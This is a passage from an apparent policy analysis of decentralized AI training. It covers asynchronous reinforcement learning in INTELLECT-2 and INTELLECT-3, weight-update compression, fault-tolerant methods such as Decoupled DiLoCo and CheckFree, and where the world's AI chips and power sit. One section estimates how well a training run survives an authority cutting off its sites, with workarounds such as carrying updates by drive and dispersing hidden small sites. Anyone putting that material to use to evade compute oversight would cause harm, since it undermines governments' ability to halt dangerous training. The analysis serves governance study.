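6. The trainer collects a full batch of accepted answers and updates the model again. In the meantime, the workers have been writing more answers with the older weights.

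INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps, so the trainer would update version 10 of the model, for example, using answers that version 8 had written. The risk is that the trainer learns from answers the current model would no longer give. Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its scores rose as quickly as with synchronous training. That is encouraging, but the model was small and its answers were short.

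Training for a later Prime Intellect model, INTELLECT-3, tolerated longer delays. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-3* that workers switched to new weights as soon as they arrived, even in the middle of an answer. The system discarded any answer written by more than eight versions of the model, which wasted the work of generating it. It also divided the probability that the trainer's model gave each token by the probability that the worker's model gave it, and ignored the token if the ratio was below 0.5 or above 5. For example, if the worker's model gave a token a 10% chance and the trainer's gave it 60%, the ratio was 6 and the system ignored the token.

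Developers with a single cluster also accept some staleness, because otherwise the slowest answer in a batch holds up all the chips. Prime Intellect's model announcement, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), calls asynchronous training the only practical way to train efficiently on long tasks. This may be too strong, since the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one asynchronous and one synchronous stage of reinforcement learning for the same model. Software that tolerates delays inside one building needs fewer changes to work across several.

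### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 285,000 math and programming problems. At each step, the workers supplied 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. Prime Intellect ran the trainer and the validators on machines it trusted, while anyone with suitable hardware could contribute a worker. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines contributed.

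Sending new weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, collecting enough verified answers for a batch took about another 29 minutes, while each training step took 21 minutes. The supply of answers therefore seems to have limited the speed more than the network did, and more workers could have fixed that.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as training on them, so the workers did over 80% of the computing. This ratio is hard to interpret. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and generating takes two, so the workers would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every one used in training. The system did discard groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, but a ratio that high would mean a lot of waste. The figure may instead reflect the number of operations the chips could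 have done at their rated speed. Chips run far below that speed when generating text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

The gains over QwQ-32B were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
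| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain amounts to less than one problem. Prime Intellect also tried to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a length the user asks for, but the model did not learn to do this.

Even these gains may not be real. Kryś and colleagues point to later benchmarking by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than its base model, QwQ-32B. They say the cause could be decentralized training or problems that affect reinforcement learning in general. The second is plausible because QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left little to gain. Jaghouar and colleagues also found QwQ-32B less stable to train than a similar model without that history. INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that this training produces a better model, though it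 is good evidence that strangers' machines can supply a trainer with usable answers.

### The size of a weight broadcast

The weights of INTELLECT-2 take up 62 gigabytes, or 496 gigabits. Sending them in 14 minutes requires about 590 megabits per second to each worker. If each of the 4,096 answers the workers send back is 10,000 tokens long and each token takes four bytes, a whole batch is 164 megabytes, almost 400 times smaller than one copy of the weights. The workers split the upload between them.

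| What crosses the link | Size | At 100 Mbps | At 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, to one worker | 62 GB | 83 min | 8 min |
| All answers for one step | 164 MB | 13 s | 1.3 s |
| One worker's share, with 100 workers | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s | 0.01 s |

The proofs that workers attach would add to the last two rows, but most of the traffic would still flow toward the workers. This suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload. But the relay servers have to send a copy of each version to every worker. With 100 workers, that is 6.2 terabytes per version, or about 59 gigabits per second for 14 minutes.

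A weight broadcast is about half the size of the uncompressed update that a DiLoCo replica of the same model would send. The larger advantage of reinforcement learning is that workers keep writing useful answers with the old weights while the new ones are in transit, and they never have to send back an update of that size.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Most of a broadcast repeats numbers that the workers already have. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the weights a worker uses stay exactly the same from one training step to the next.

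The reason is rounding. The trainer keeps each weight in 32 bits, but the workers run a 16-bit version of the model, in which a weight changes only if it moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Reinforcement learning uses small steps to keep training stable, and at the learning rate in these experiments a weight typically moves by about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.01 would have to move in the same direction for about 13 steps before the workers' version changed. The small changes add up in the trainer's 32-bit copy, so they aren't lost.

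Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Each worker still ends up with exactly the same model as if it had downloaded every weight. In tests over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, the average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, or about 130 times smaller.

The same reduction would shrink INTELLECT-2's broadcast to about 480 megabytes, which takes 38 seconds at 100 megabits per second. INTELLECT-2 made eight small updates between broadcasts, so more weights would have changed each time, though its learning rate was ten times lower. Nobody has reported testing PULSESync on a model this large. A new worker would still have to download the full weights once. The method would save much less in pre-training, where learning rates are far higher.

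### Why INTELLECT-3 stayed in one place

INTELLECT-3 is larger than INTELLECT-2, with 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips connected at 400 gigabits per second. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. The run shows that the asynchronous software works at this size, but not that it works over slow links.

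Prime Intellect didn't explain in its announcement why it used one site. One likely reason is that the stage before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on billions of tokens of example answers, needed the fast network because it used ordinary data parallelism across all 512 chips. Once Prime Intellect had the cluster, it was presumably simplest to use it for both stages.

The tasks were also harder to hand out to strangers. The programming exercises ran the model's code in more than 4,000 isolated environments at once. For software engineering tasks, Prime Intellect kept over 20,000 prepared copies of software projects. INTELLECT-2's workers had run the model's code themselves, but Jaghouar and colleagues warned that the safeguards were only adequate for simple exercises.

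Slow links would have caused delays but probably wouldn't have prevented the training. At 16 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-3's weights take up 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. A training step took about 25 minutes, so the weights would have been nearly two steps old on arrival, well within the limit of eight steps. Sending only the changes might have cut the delay to under a minute. However, Miahi and Belilovsky explain the savings for Adam-type optimizers, and INTELLECT-3 used a different optimizer, Muon.

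### The trainer and the base model

During reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 used 44 servers to generate answers and 16 to train, so 27% of its chips were used for training. With the same split, a run on 100,000 chips would use 27,000 for training, which would need a much smaller site than the whole run but still a large data center. INTELLECT-2 also relied on central services to register workers and assign their tasks, which its developers acknowledged were potential single points of failure.

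A developer could also divide the trainer among several sites. Miahi and Belilovsky tried this with DiLoCo and with their own compressed version, PULSELoCo, using four trainers and models of up to 7 billion parameters. PULSELoCo was about as accurate as DiLoCo on mathematics problems, while each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5. With 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, PULSELoCo would need 2.6 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 90% of the time.

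The trainers had to synchronize every four or eight steps, compared with every few hundred in some pre-training runs. Workers in this setup received new weights only when the trainers synchronized, so with longer intervals they generated answers using weights that were too out of date. These results suggest that a few well-connected sites could share the trainer's work, but they don't show that hundreds of small sites could.

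Reinforcement learning also needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because a group of answers that are all wrong gives it nothing to learn from. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 both started from models that other companies had pre-trained and released, so their developers avoided pre-training, the stage that is hardest to spread over slow links.

### How much computing has moved to this stage

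DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, but later work has used far more. INTELLECT-3 used 512 chips for two months, or about 740,000 chip-hours. That is almost 150 times as many, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from start to finish. The comparison is rough because INTELLECT-3's total includes fine-tuning and experiments, while DeepSeek's leaves experiments out.

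Neither model shows how the largest developers divide their computing today. Epoch AI's analysis of internet training doesn't estimate the share of frontier computing that goes to reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to make up a growing share of the work as models attempt harder problems and fewer answers succeed.

The effect of such a shift can be estimated from INTELLECT-3's training run, where 73% of the chips generated answers. If half of a developer's chip time went to reinforcement learning, scattered workers could do about 37% of the total. If reinforcement learning took 90%, they could do about 66%, and the remaining third would go to pre-training and the trainer.

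## What happens when sites are cut off during a run

The chokepoint argument assumes that disconnecting facilities stops a training run. In an ordinary run, losing even one chip stops the computation, at least for a few minutes, because no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. Chips fail often in large runs, so companies' engineers have worked on keeping a run going when it loses part of its hardware.

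### Surviving failures on a fast network

When a chip fails in an ordinary run, all the others stop, load the last saved copy of the model and start again. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, reports that this works well enough with 32,000 chips, where restarts take up about 3% to 5% of the training time. With 100,000 chips, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so the chips may train for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

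Their solution is to divide the chips into 10 to 20 replicas and restart only the replica with the failed chip. The others go on training, although they still exchange gradients at every step. The returning replica catches up with a simple trick:

1. While the others train step 100, it copies the model as it stood after step 99 from one of them.
2. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero to the sum.
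3. It receives the same total gradient as everyone else and applies it, so all replicas start step 101 identical.

In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. The replicas were in neighbouring buildings with a fast network between them. If a run's owner has such a network, the run can survive the loss of a building without any low-bandwidth method.

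### How Decoupled DiLoCo continues without a replica

Ordinary DiLoCo tolerates slow links but still makes every replica wait for the slowest one at each outer step. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. It divides the model into 24 fragments and merges one of them at each training step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes it, a merge works like this:

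1. Each replica trains on its own data and reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. A central program, the synchronizer, waits until a minimum number of replicas have reported. In most of Google's experiments this minimum is one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer for others, usually for no more than the length of a training step. This is the grace period.
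4. It collects the fragment from the replicas that reported and merges their changes, giving more weight to those that processed more text. An absent replica has a weight of zero.
5. It takes the outer step and sends the new fragment to all connected replicas. They overwrite their own version and carry on, having trained in the meantime.

A replica's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its number of tokens per step. Suppose one replica has done 24 steps of 1 million tokens, and another has lost a quarter of its chips and done 24 steps of 750,000. The first has processed 24 million tokens and the second 18 million. In millions, their weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 18 × 0.75 = 13.5, so the first replica gets 64% of the total weight and the second 36%.

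The grace period improved the model's performance when Google tested it with two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. Without a grace period, the synchronizer usually merged the work of only one replica at a time, and the model averaged 51.4% on text benchmarks and 25.7% on image benchmarks. With a grace period, no chips were idle and the model averaged 55.3% and 37.0%, about the same as when the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas.

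For most of the model, the synchronizer also averages the length and direction of the replicas' changes separately. A plain average gets shorter as replicas are added, so its length would roughly double if six of eight replicas dropped out. Google introduced separate averaging to make the outer step easier to tune, but it should also keep the step size stable when replicas drop out.

A replica that returns after a short interruption continues with its old parameters and receives the current fragments one by one. After a longer absence, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy replica, then applies the updates that arrived during the transfer. The other replicas don't have to stop unless the transfer takes more than 24 steps.

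### The simulated failures

Google ran this method with real chips across four regions, but its failure figures come from a simulation. Each simulated chip fails at random, on average once a year, so with 1.2 million chips there is a failure about every 26 seconds. When a chip fails, the whole block of chips around it drops out and returns after a random delay.

The table shows goodput, the share of available machine time spent on useful training steps. "Elastic" training can regroup around failed chips and continue without them, though all the chips pause while it regroups.

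| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One replica, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Two replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A run with eight replicas has about the same goodput as a single elastic replica with an eighth as many chips, because a failure interrupts only one replica. At 1.2 million chips and eight replicas, at least one replica was training almost all the time.

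In the announcement, Douillard compares 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27% for data parallelism that can't regroup after a failure. Elastic training is a fairer baseline because Google already had it for Gemini 2.5. It reaches 58%, so Decoupled DiLoCo does about 1.5 times as much useful work, rather than 3.3 times.

The simulation also assumes a high failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues expect one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 chips at Meta, which means that each chip fails about once every 3.4 years. At that rate, it would take about 4 million chips to produce as many failures as the simulation has with 1.2 million. Even with Google's assumed failure rate, Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage over elastic training is only 10 percentage points for runs of 150,000 chips.

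To find out whether failures harm the model, Google trained real models on far fewer chips and removed replicas and parts of batches according to the simulated failures. The announced averages, 64.4% for data parallelism and 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo, nearly match the paper's results for its 5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Simulated failures | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
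|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | none | 70.1% | 58.7% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight replicas | none | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight replicas | 1.2 million chips | 69.8% | 58.6% |

The failures made no visible difference, and the same was true for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters. In a harsher test, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model using two replicas, with as many failures as 2.4 million chips would have, so only 54% of the machine time was useful. The model's average score fell from 55.1% to 54.4% on text tests and rose from 36.8% to 37.2% on image tests. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

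### Replicas that leave and messages that never arrive

The original DiLoCo experiments included two tests that more closely resemble a deliberate cut. In one, Douillard and colleagues changed the number of replicas during training. Some runs dropped from eight replicas to four halfway through, others went from eight to one in stages, and the removed replicas were not restored. The final quality depended on the total amount of computing in the run and hardly on when that computing took place. A run that went from eight replicas to four performed about as well as one that went from four to eight.

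In the other test, each replica's update had a fixed chance of getting lost. A replica whose update was lost continued from its own parameters for another 500 steps. When half of all updates were lost, perplexity spiked temporarily during training but ended only 2.1% worse, even though each replica trained on a different kind of text. The models in these tests were small, and a replica that missed one exchange usually made the next or the one after.

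Google later tested larger changes in the number of replicas with Decoupled DiLoCo. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent replicas and repeatedly added up to 12 more, as if borrowing machines that were idle at night. Each time the extra replicas left, the run lost up to three quarters of its total. The run took 38% less time than one with only the four permanent replicas, used the same total computing, and had benchmark averages within 0.1 points of that run's. INTELLECT-1, whose servers joined and left during training, shows that this also works outside a simulation.

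### Six deliberate cuts

We can use these results to estimate what a deliberate cut would do. Suppose a run is expected to take 100 days and an authority intervenes at the end of day 50. Except where noted in the table, the run uses Decoupled DiLoCo at eight equal sites, each with a complete replica and a copy of the training data. Half the work remains at that point, which is 8 × 50 = 400 site-days.

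| What the authority cuts | What survives | Total length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The only site of an ordinary run | A saved copy, if it is stored elsewhere | 100 days plus the search for equivalent chips |
| Two of eight sites | Six complete replicas | 117 days |
| Seven of eight sites | One complete replica | Up to 450 days |
| All links between the sites, but no power | Eight complete replicas, drifting apart | About 100 days if the links soon return, up to 450 if they never do |
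| Only the synchronizer | Eight complete replicas | 100 days plus the time to replace it |
| Every holder of one group of layers, in a run that splits the model among eight sites | The other layers, and perhaps a saved copy | 107 days if the other sites have room for the missing layers |

If a run has only one site, cutting it off stops training immediately, as the chokepoint argument predicts. But Salpekar and colleagues save the model to remote storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so an owner who did the same would lose at most about 33 minutes of work. A 100-day run stopped halfway would take 107 days in total if the owner got an equally large cluster a week later. With a quarter as many chips, the second half would take 200 days and the whole run 250, not counting any delay in getting the chips. Without any chips, the run is over. If the only saved copy is in the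 building that the authority has closed, the owner would have to start from the beginning even with a new cluster.

**If two of the eight sites are cut off**, the other six need 400 ÷ 6 ≈ 67 days to finish the remaining work, so the run takes 17% longer. The two sites' unmerged work is at most 24 steps, or eight minutes at 20 seconds per step. The owner could instead accept a slightly worse model and stop on day 100, with seven eighths of the planned computing done. By the DiLoCo scaling law described earlier, this would raise the model's loss by less than 1%.

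If k sites are lost, the run takes 50 + 400 ÷ (8 − k) days. Losing four sites brings it to 150 days, and losing five brings it to 183. To at least double the length of the run, an authority would have to shut down six of the eight sites at this point.

If **seven of the eight sites** are cut off, the last site can still finish the run, because it has the whole model and Google's synchronizer needs only one replica. It would take 400 days. It may take less time because training with one replica uses computing more efficiently than training with eight. If the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI inferred for eight replicas disappeared after the cut, the whole run would take about 320 days. That is still a severe delay in a field where the best models are replaced every few months. The company would probably rent chips elsewhere, which would be easy because the surviving site has a current copy of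 the model.

**All links are cut, but every site keeps power.** Every site can keep training, because a Decoupled DiLoCo replica never waits for the synchronizer. However, the eight replicas are now training eight different models. How much this matters depends on how long the cut lasts. Douillard and colleagues tested exchanges as rare as every 2,000 steps, which is about 11 hours at 20 seconds per step. A cut of a few hours is therefore within the tested range, at least for small models. A week is about 30,000 steps, after which the replicas may have drifted too far apart for averaging to work well.

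If the links never return, each site has to finish the run alone, which takes as long as if the other seven had lost power. But the authority would have to keep all the links closed, including slow ones. The owner could also carry the updates by car, since a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on one portable drive. With one trip a day, the sites would exchange updates every 4,320 steps, about twice the longest interval in the 2023 experiments.

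Other methods depend more on the links between sites. If the sites hold different layers of the model, training stops as soon as one is cut off. In reinforcement learning, the trainer runs out of fresh answers when it loses contact with the workers that generate them.

**If only the synchronizer is cut off,** the replicas again train separately, so a long outage has the same effect as cutting the links. But the synchronizer is far easier to replace than a site, because it runs on ordinary processors and holds only the parameters and the outer momentum. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, at four bytes per number, that is about 5.4 terabytes, which a few large servers can hold in memory. Google's system saves the synchronizer's state regularly, so the owner could start a new one from the last saved copy. The owner could probably also rebuild the parameters by averaging the replicas and let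 the momentum build up again.

How long this would take is uncertain. Google runs the synchronizer on especially reliable machines, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports no test in which it fails. An owner who has prepared a spare might lose only minutes. An authority that also seized the saved copies and the accounts used to run the system could cause a much longer delay. Some other systems have no such machine to seize, because their replicas average their updates directly with one another.

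When a run splits the model across machines, losing every machine that holds the same group of layers can stop the run, even if the machines in the run are widely scattered. An operator could easily create this weakness by accident. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) points out that an operator would probably rent the machines with the same layers in one place, because they have to exchange gradients at every training step. An authority could then stop the whole run by closing that place.

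With a saved copy, the seven remaining sites could divide the missing layers among themselves, if each has room for about 14% more. The second half would then take about 57 days instead of 50 (50 × 8 ÷ 7). If they don't have the room, training stops until the owner finds new machines.

If no copy of the missing layers was saved, the owner can still approximate them. CheckFree, a method proposed by Blagoev and colleagues, replaces them with a weighted average of the layers on either side and then continues training. This works because neighbouring layers in a language model do partly similar things. A variant called CheckFree+ can also restore the first and last groups of layers. For part of the training, it swaps the first two groups with each other and does the same with the last two, so that each group learns to do what its neighbour does.

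The experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters divided into six groups, each with a 16% chance of disappearing every hour. After 30,000 steps, perplexity on web text was 17.6 with CheckFree and 17.1 with CheckFree+, compared with 16.1 without failures. The model had to recover many times, so a single cut should do less damage. But neither version can restore two adjacent groups that disappear together, and an authority that knew how the model was divided could deliberately cut off such a pair. The experiments also simulated the separate machines on one server with eight chips.

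### Accidents and deliberate cuts

The main objection to using this evidence is that accidental failures differ from a deliberate shutdown. In Google's simulation, chips fail independently and come back. An authority would cut off many sites at once, keep them off and look for the rest. It would also choose its targets, probably starting with the synchronizer, the saved copies and the people in charge. Independent failures are extremely unlikely to take out seven of eight sites together, so goodput under random failures is almost useless for estimating how often a run would survive an attack.

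The simulated losses were also mostly too small to show what happens when many sites are cut off. Goodput of 88% means that 12% of the machine time was lost, about the same as losing one site in eight. The simulation of 2.4 million chips lost 20%, slightly less than losing two sites in eight. Only the runs with two replicas lost close to half of their capacity, and even those losses were spread over thousands of short interruptions.

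The evidence is stronger on what happens inside the algorithm. The synchronizer gives a site that has lost power a weight of zero and merges the rest, whether the cause is a court order or a broken electrical transformer. The 2023 runs that shrank from eight replicas to four or to one show that permanently losing replicas doesn't have to ruin the model. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a run that permanently loses some of its sites will slow down roughly in proportion to the loss and still produce a normal model. Nobody has shown this for a model close to the size of the largest ones, or for a run that loses most of its sites and its synchronizer on the same day.

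## Where the chips and the power are

A training run that has lost a site can return to full speed only if its owner can get chips elsewhere. Whichever site is lost, most AI chips are at other sites, and several million don't belong to the largest companies. But nearly all of these chips are presumably in data centers. Outside data centers, the main stock of usable hardware is graphics cards in home computers, which are poorly suited to large models.

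### Outside the largest site

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, had about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total.

Both numbers have grown a lot since then. By late November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The world total for late 2026 can be estimated as follows:

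- By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.
- In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, which Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, gives as 65.5% of the total. All manufacturers together therefore shipped about 4.5 million.
- Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 26% per quarter.
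- At that rate, sales in the first three quarters of 2026 were 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 22 million, for a total of about 42 million.

If it takes about three months to install new chips, roughly 42 million should be running by the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 has about 3.5% of them. If quarterly sales had not grown since 2025, the total would be 34 million and Colossus 2's share 4.4%. The largest site's share has therefore about doubled in a year, but over 95% of the chips are still elsewhere.

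The table shows the five largest sites by computing power. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw, without the cooling.

| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Share of 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 3.5% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.4% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.9% |
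| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.8% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.8% |

Epoch AI estimates these sizes from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that a power estimate has about a one-in-five chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.4. That ranking, from early November, still listed New Carlisle first.

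Closing all five sites would remove about 12% of the world's AI computing power. One of the largest training runs probably needs less than 1% of the total. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 8-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, it performs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest runs now take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, as past growth suggests, finishing one in 100 days would require about 390,000 H100-equivalents.

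So there are enough chips outside the five sites for about 95 such runs at once. Most of these chips are busy with other work, so a developer that loses a site would have to outbid or displace another user. But large developers already use several sites. Anthropic, for example, uses at least six, which belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, according to Epoch AI.

### Outside the largest companies

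Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Everyone else owned the other 29% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.9 million. Chinese companies owned about 1 million of these, not counting smuggled chips. SpaceXAI, which is not one of the five, had about 560,000 at its two Colossus sites. The remaining 4.3 million or so belonged to cloud companies such as CoreWeave and to many other owners. This is about eleven times what a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP needs, so enough hardware for a very large run exists outside the five biggest companies. But nobody outside those five controls it as a single pool, and the five companies' share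 was growing.

The companies that use AI chips also often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Meta and Microsoft rent some of theirs from smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. An authority that wanted to stop one developer would therefore often have to go through the chips' owner, which could cut off that developer without shutting down the data center.

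Some of the world's AI computing power is hard to locate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the total. Some of the rest may be missing only because the database focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will draw at least about 100 megawatts when complete, or because researchers haven't added it yet. Coverage was 26% in the spring, before they added more sites. But Epoch AI says data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and may together use a lot of power.

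The chips are more concentrated by country than by site. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US government alone could therefore order the shutdown of most of the world's AI chips, even though they are at many sites.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

A training run spread over more sites needs both chips and power at each site. Epoch AI's plan for 10 gigawatts across 23 sites beside gas plants is the most detailed public attempt to show how a company could do this. The plants have spare power because many run only when demand peaks. One plant in Maryland generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year.

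Ten gigawatts would supply about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 3.7 million chips in total. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 25 times the 2 × 10^27 used above. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and works out the time for each training step like this:

- The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates.
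- To finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds.
- One gradient at 16 bits per number is about 1.15 petabits. Over links of 6 petabits per second it takes 0.19 seconds to send, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fiber.
- The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to the run, or at most five days.

This depends on the very large batch, whose size Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, the chips would have only 0.27 seconds per update, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. The company would then need faster links or a method such as DiLoCo. However, Epoch AI chose pure pre-training as the hardest case.

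Of the network's $410 million cost, $290 million is for digging and fiber, at about $60,000 per kilometre. The other $120 million is for switches, with about 240 needed per site at $21,600 each. By comparison, the data centers would cost $90 billion to build, and the racks another $150 billion.

The plan disperses power across 23 sites. The largest has only 779 megawatts, less than 8% of the total, and an authority would have to close the nine largest to remove half the power. But by the coordinates in Epoch AI's list, two of the plants in Georgia are a few hundred metres apart, and two in New Jersey are about a kilometre apart. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings within 10 kilometres of one another as one data center, which would make each pair a single site.

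Ownership stays concentrated, since one company would presumably build the sites and would certainly control the training run. The sites would also be easy to find. Epoch AI picked the plants from a federal register of power stations that any authority could consult, and a gas plant that suddenly runs all year is noticeable even without the register.

The fiber is another weak point. The sites form a ring, so if someone cuts one cable, data can still travel the other way around, but more slowly. A second cut would split the sites into two groups. Because the sites exchange gradients at every step, training would stop until the company repaired a cable or changed the software to continue without one group.

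Epoch AI also considered using more than 1,000 sites, but saw little benefit in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them." That exception matters most to anyone who hopes to use data centers as chokepoints, because someone who expects a shutdown has a reason to build this way, while a company that only needs power does not.

### Large campuses and smaller ones

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses when they can get the power, for several reasons:

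- Every long-distance link is one more thing that can fail, and saving the model, scheduling work and synchronizing are all more complicated across sites.
- Each site needs its own permits, skilled workers and materials, and the fiber between states needs permits too.
- A single campus can run any training method, including a future one that needs much more communication. A dispersed network can only run methods that tolerate its links.

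The main reason to disperse is that utilities struggle to supply several gigawatts in one place. They also hesitate to build for one huge customer who might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers cut back their power use for about 22 hours a year. But dispersing across the plan's 23 sites wouldn't avoid every delay, because each site needs more than 200 megawatts, and requests to connect that much to the grid take over 55 months.

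So far, companies have mostly chosen to build bigger sites. From mid-2024, the largest site's electrical power doubled about every ten months. Its computing power doubled faster, about every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. The five largest planned sites would have a combined 9.1 gigawatts of IT power by 2028, ranging from 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 to 2.3 at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's plan for 23 dispersed sites has about 7.4 gigawatts of IT power after subtracting cooling and other overhead. The five campuses could therefore hold more computing hardware than the 23 dispersed sites, if the companies finish them.

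Local opposition to such campuses has revived interest in smaller ones. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) is doubtful about a proposal to replace one 1-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites, which might use spare capacity in the existing grid. In one simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. A modelled 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Splitting up a project also doesn't always avoid the rules for large customers, since half of 55 utility pricing plans apply those rules at 25 megawatts or less.

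Lorica thinks small sites suit inference (running finished models) better than training. The results for training are mixed. Core Automation, an AI company, trained a model with about 32 billion parameters at sites in the United States and Asia over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, and reported slightly better results than its baseline. Another group trained a model across three supercomputers, and the result was worse than with centralized training.

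A 25-megawatt site is small only compared with the largest campuses. If 18 megawatts go to computing and the site matches Colossus 2's 1,184 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it holds about 21,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, these could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, over 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Forty such sites could perform 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Joined by DiLoCo, they would lose about half of this by Epoch AI's rule for added replicas (40^0.195 ≈ 2), which is untested at this scale. That would leave about 2 × 10^27 FLOP of useful work, as much as the largest runs may use now. So a run of that size could plausibly fit entirely in data centers below Epoch AI's usual threshold. But it would need 840,000 H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of electricity, and utilities would still know about the 25-megawatt load at each site.

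### Graphics cards in homes

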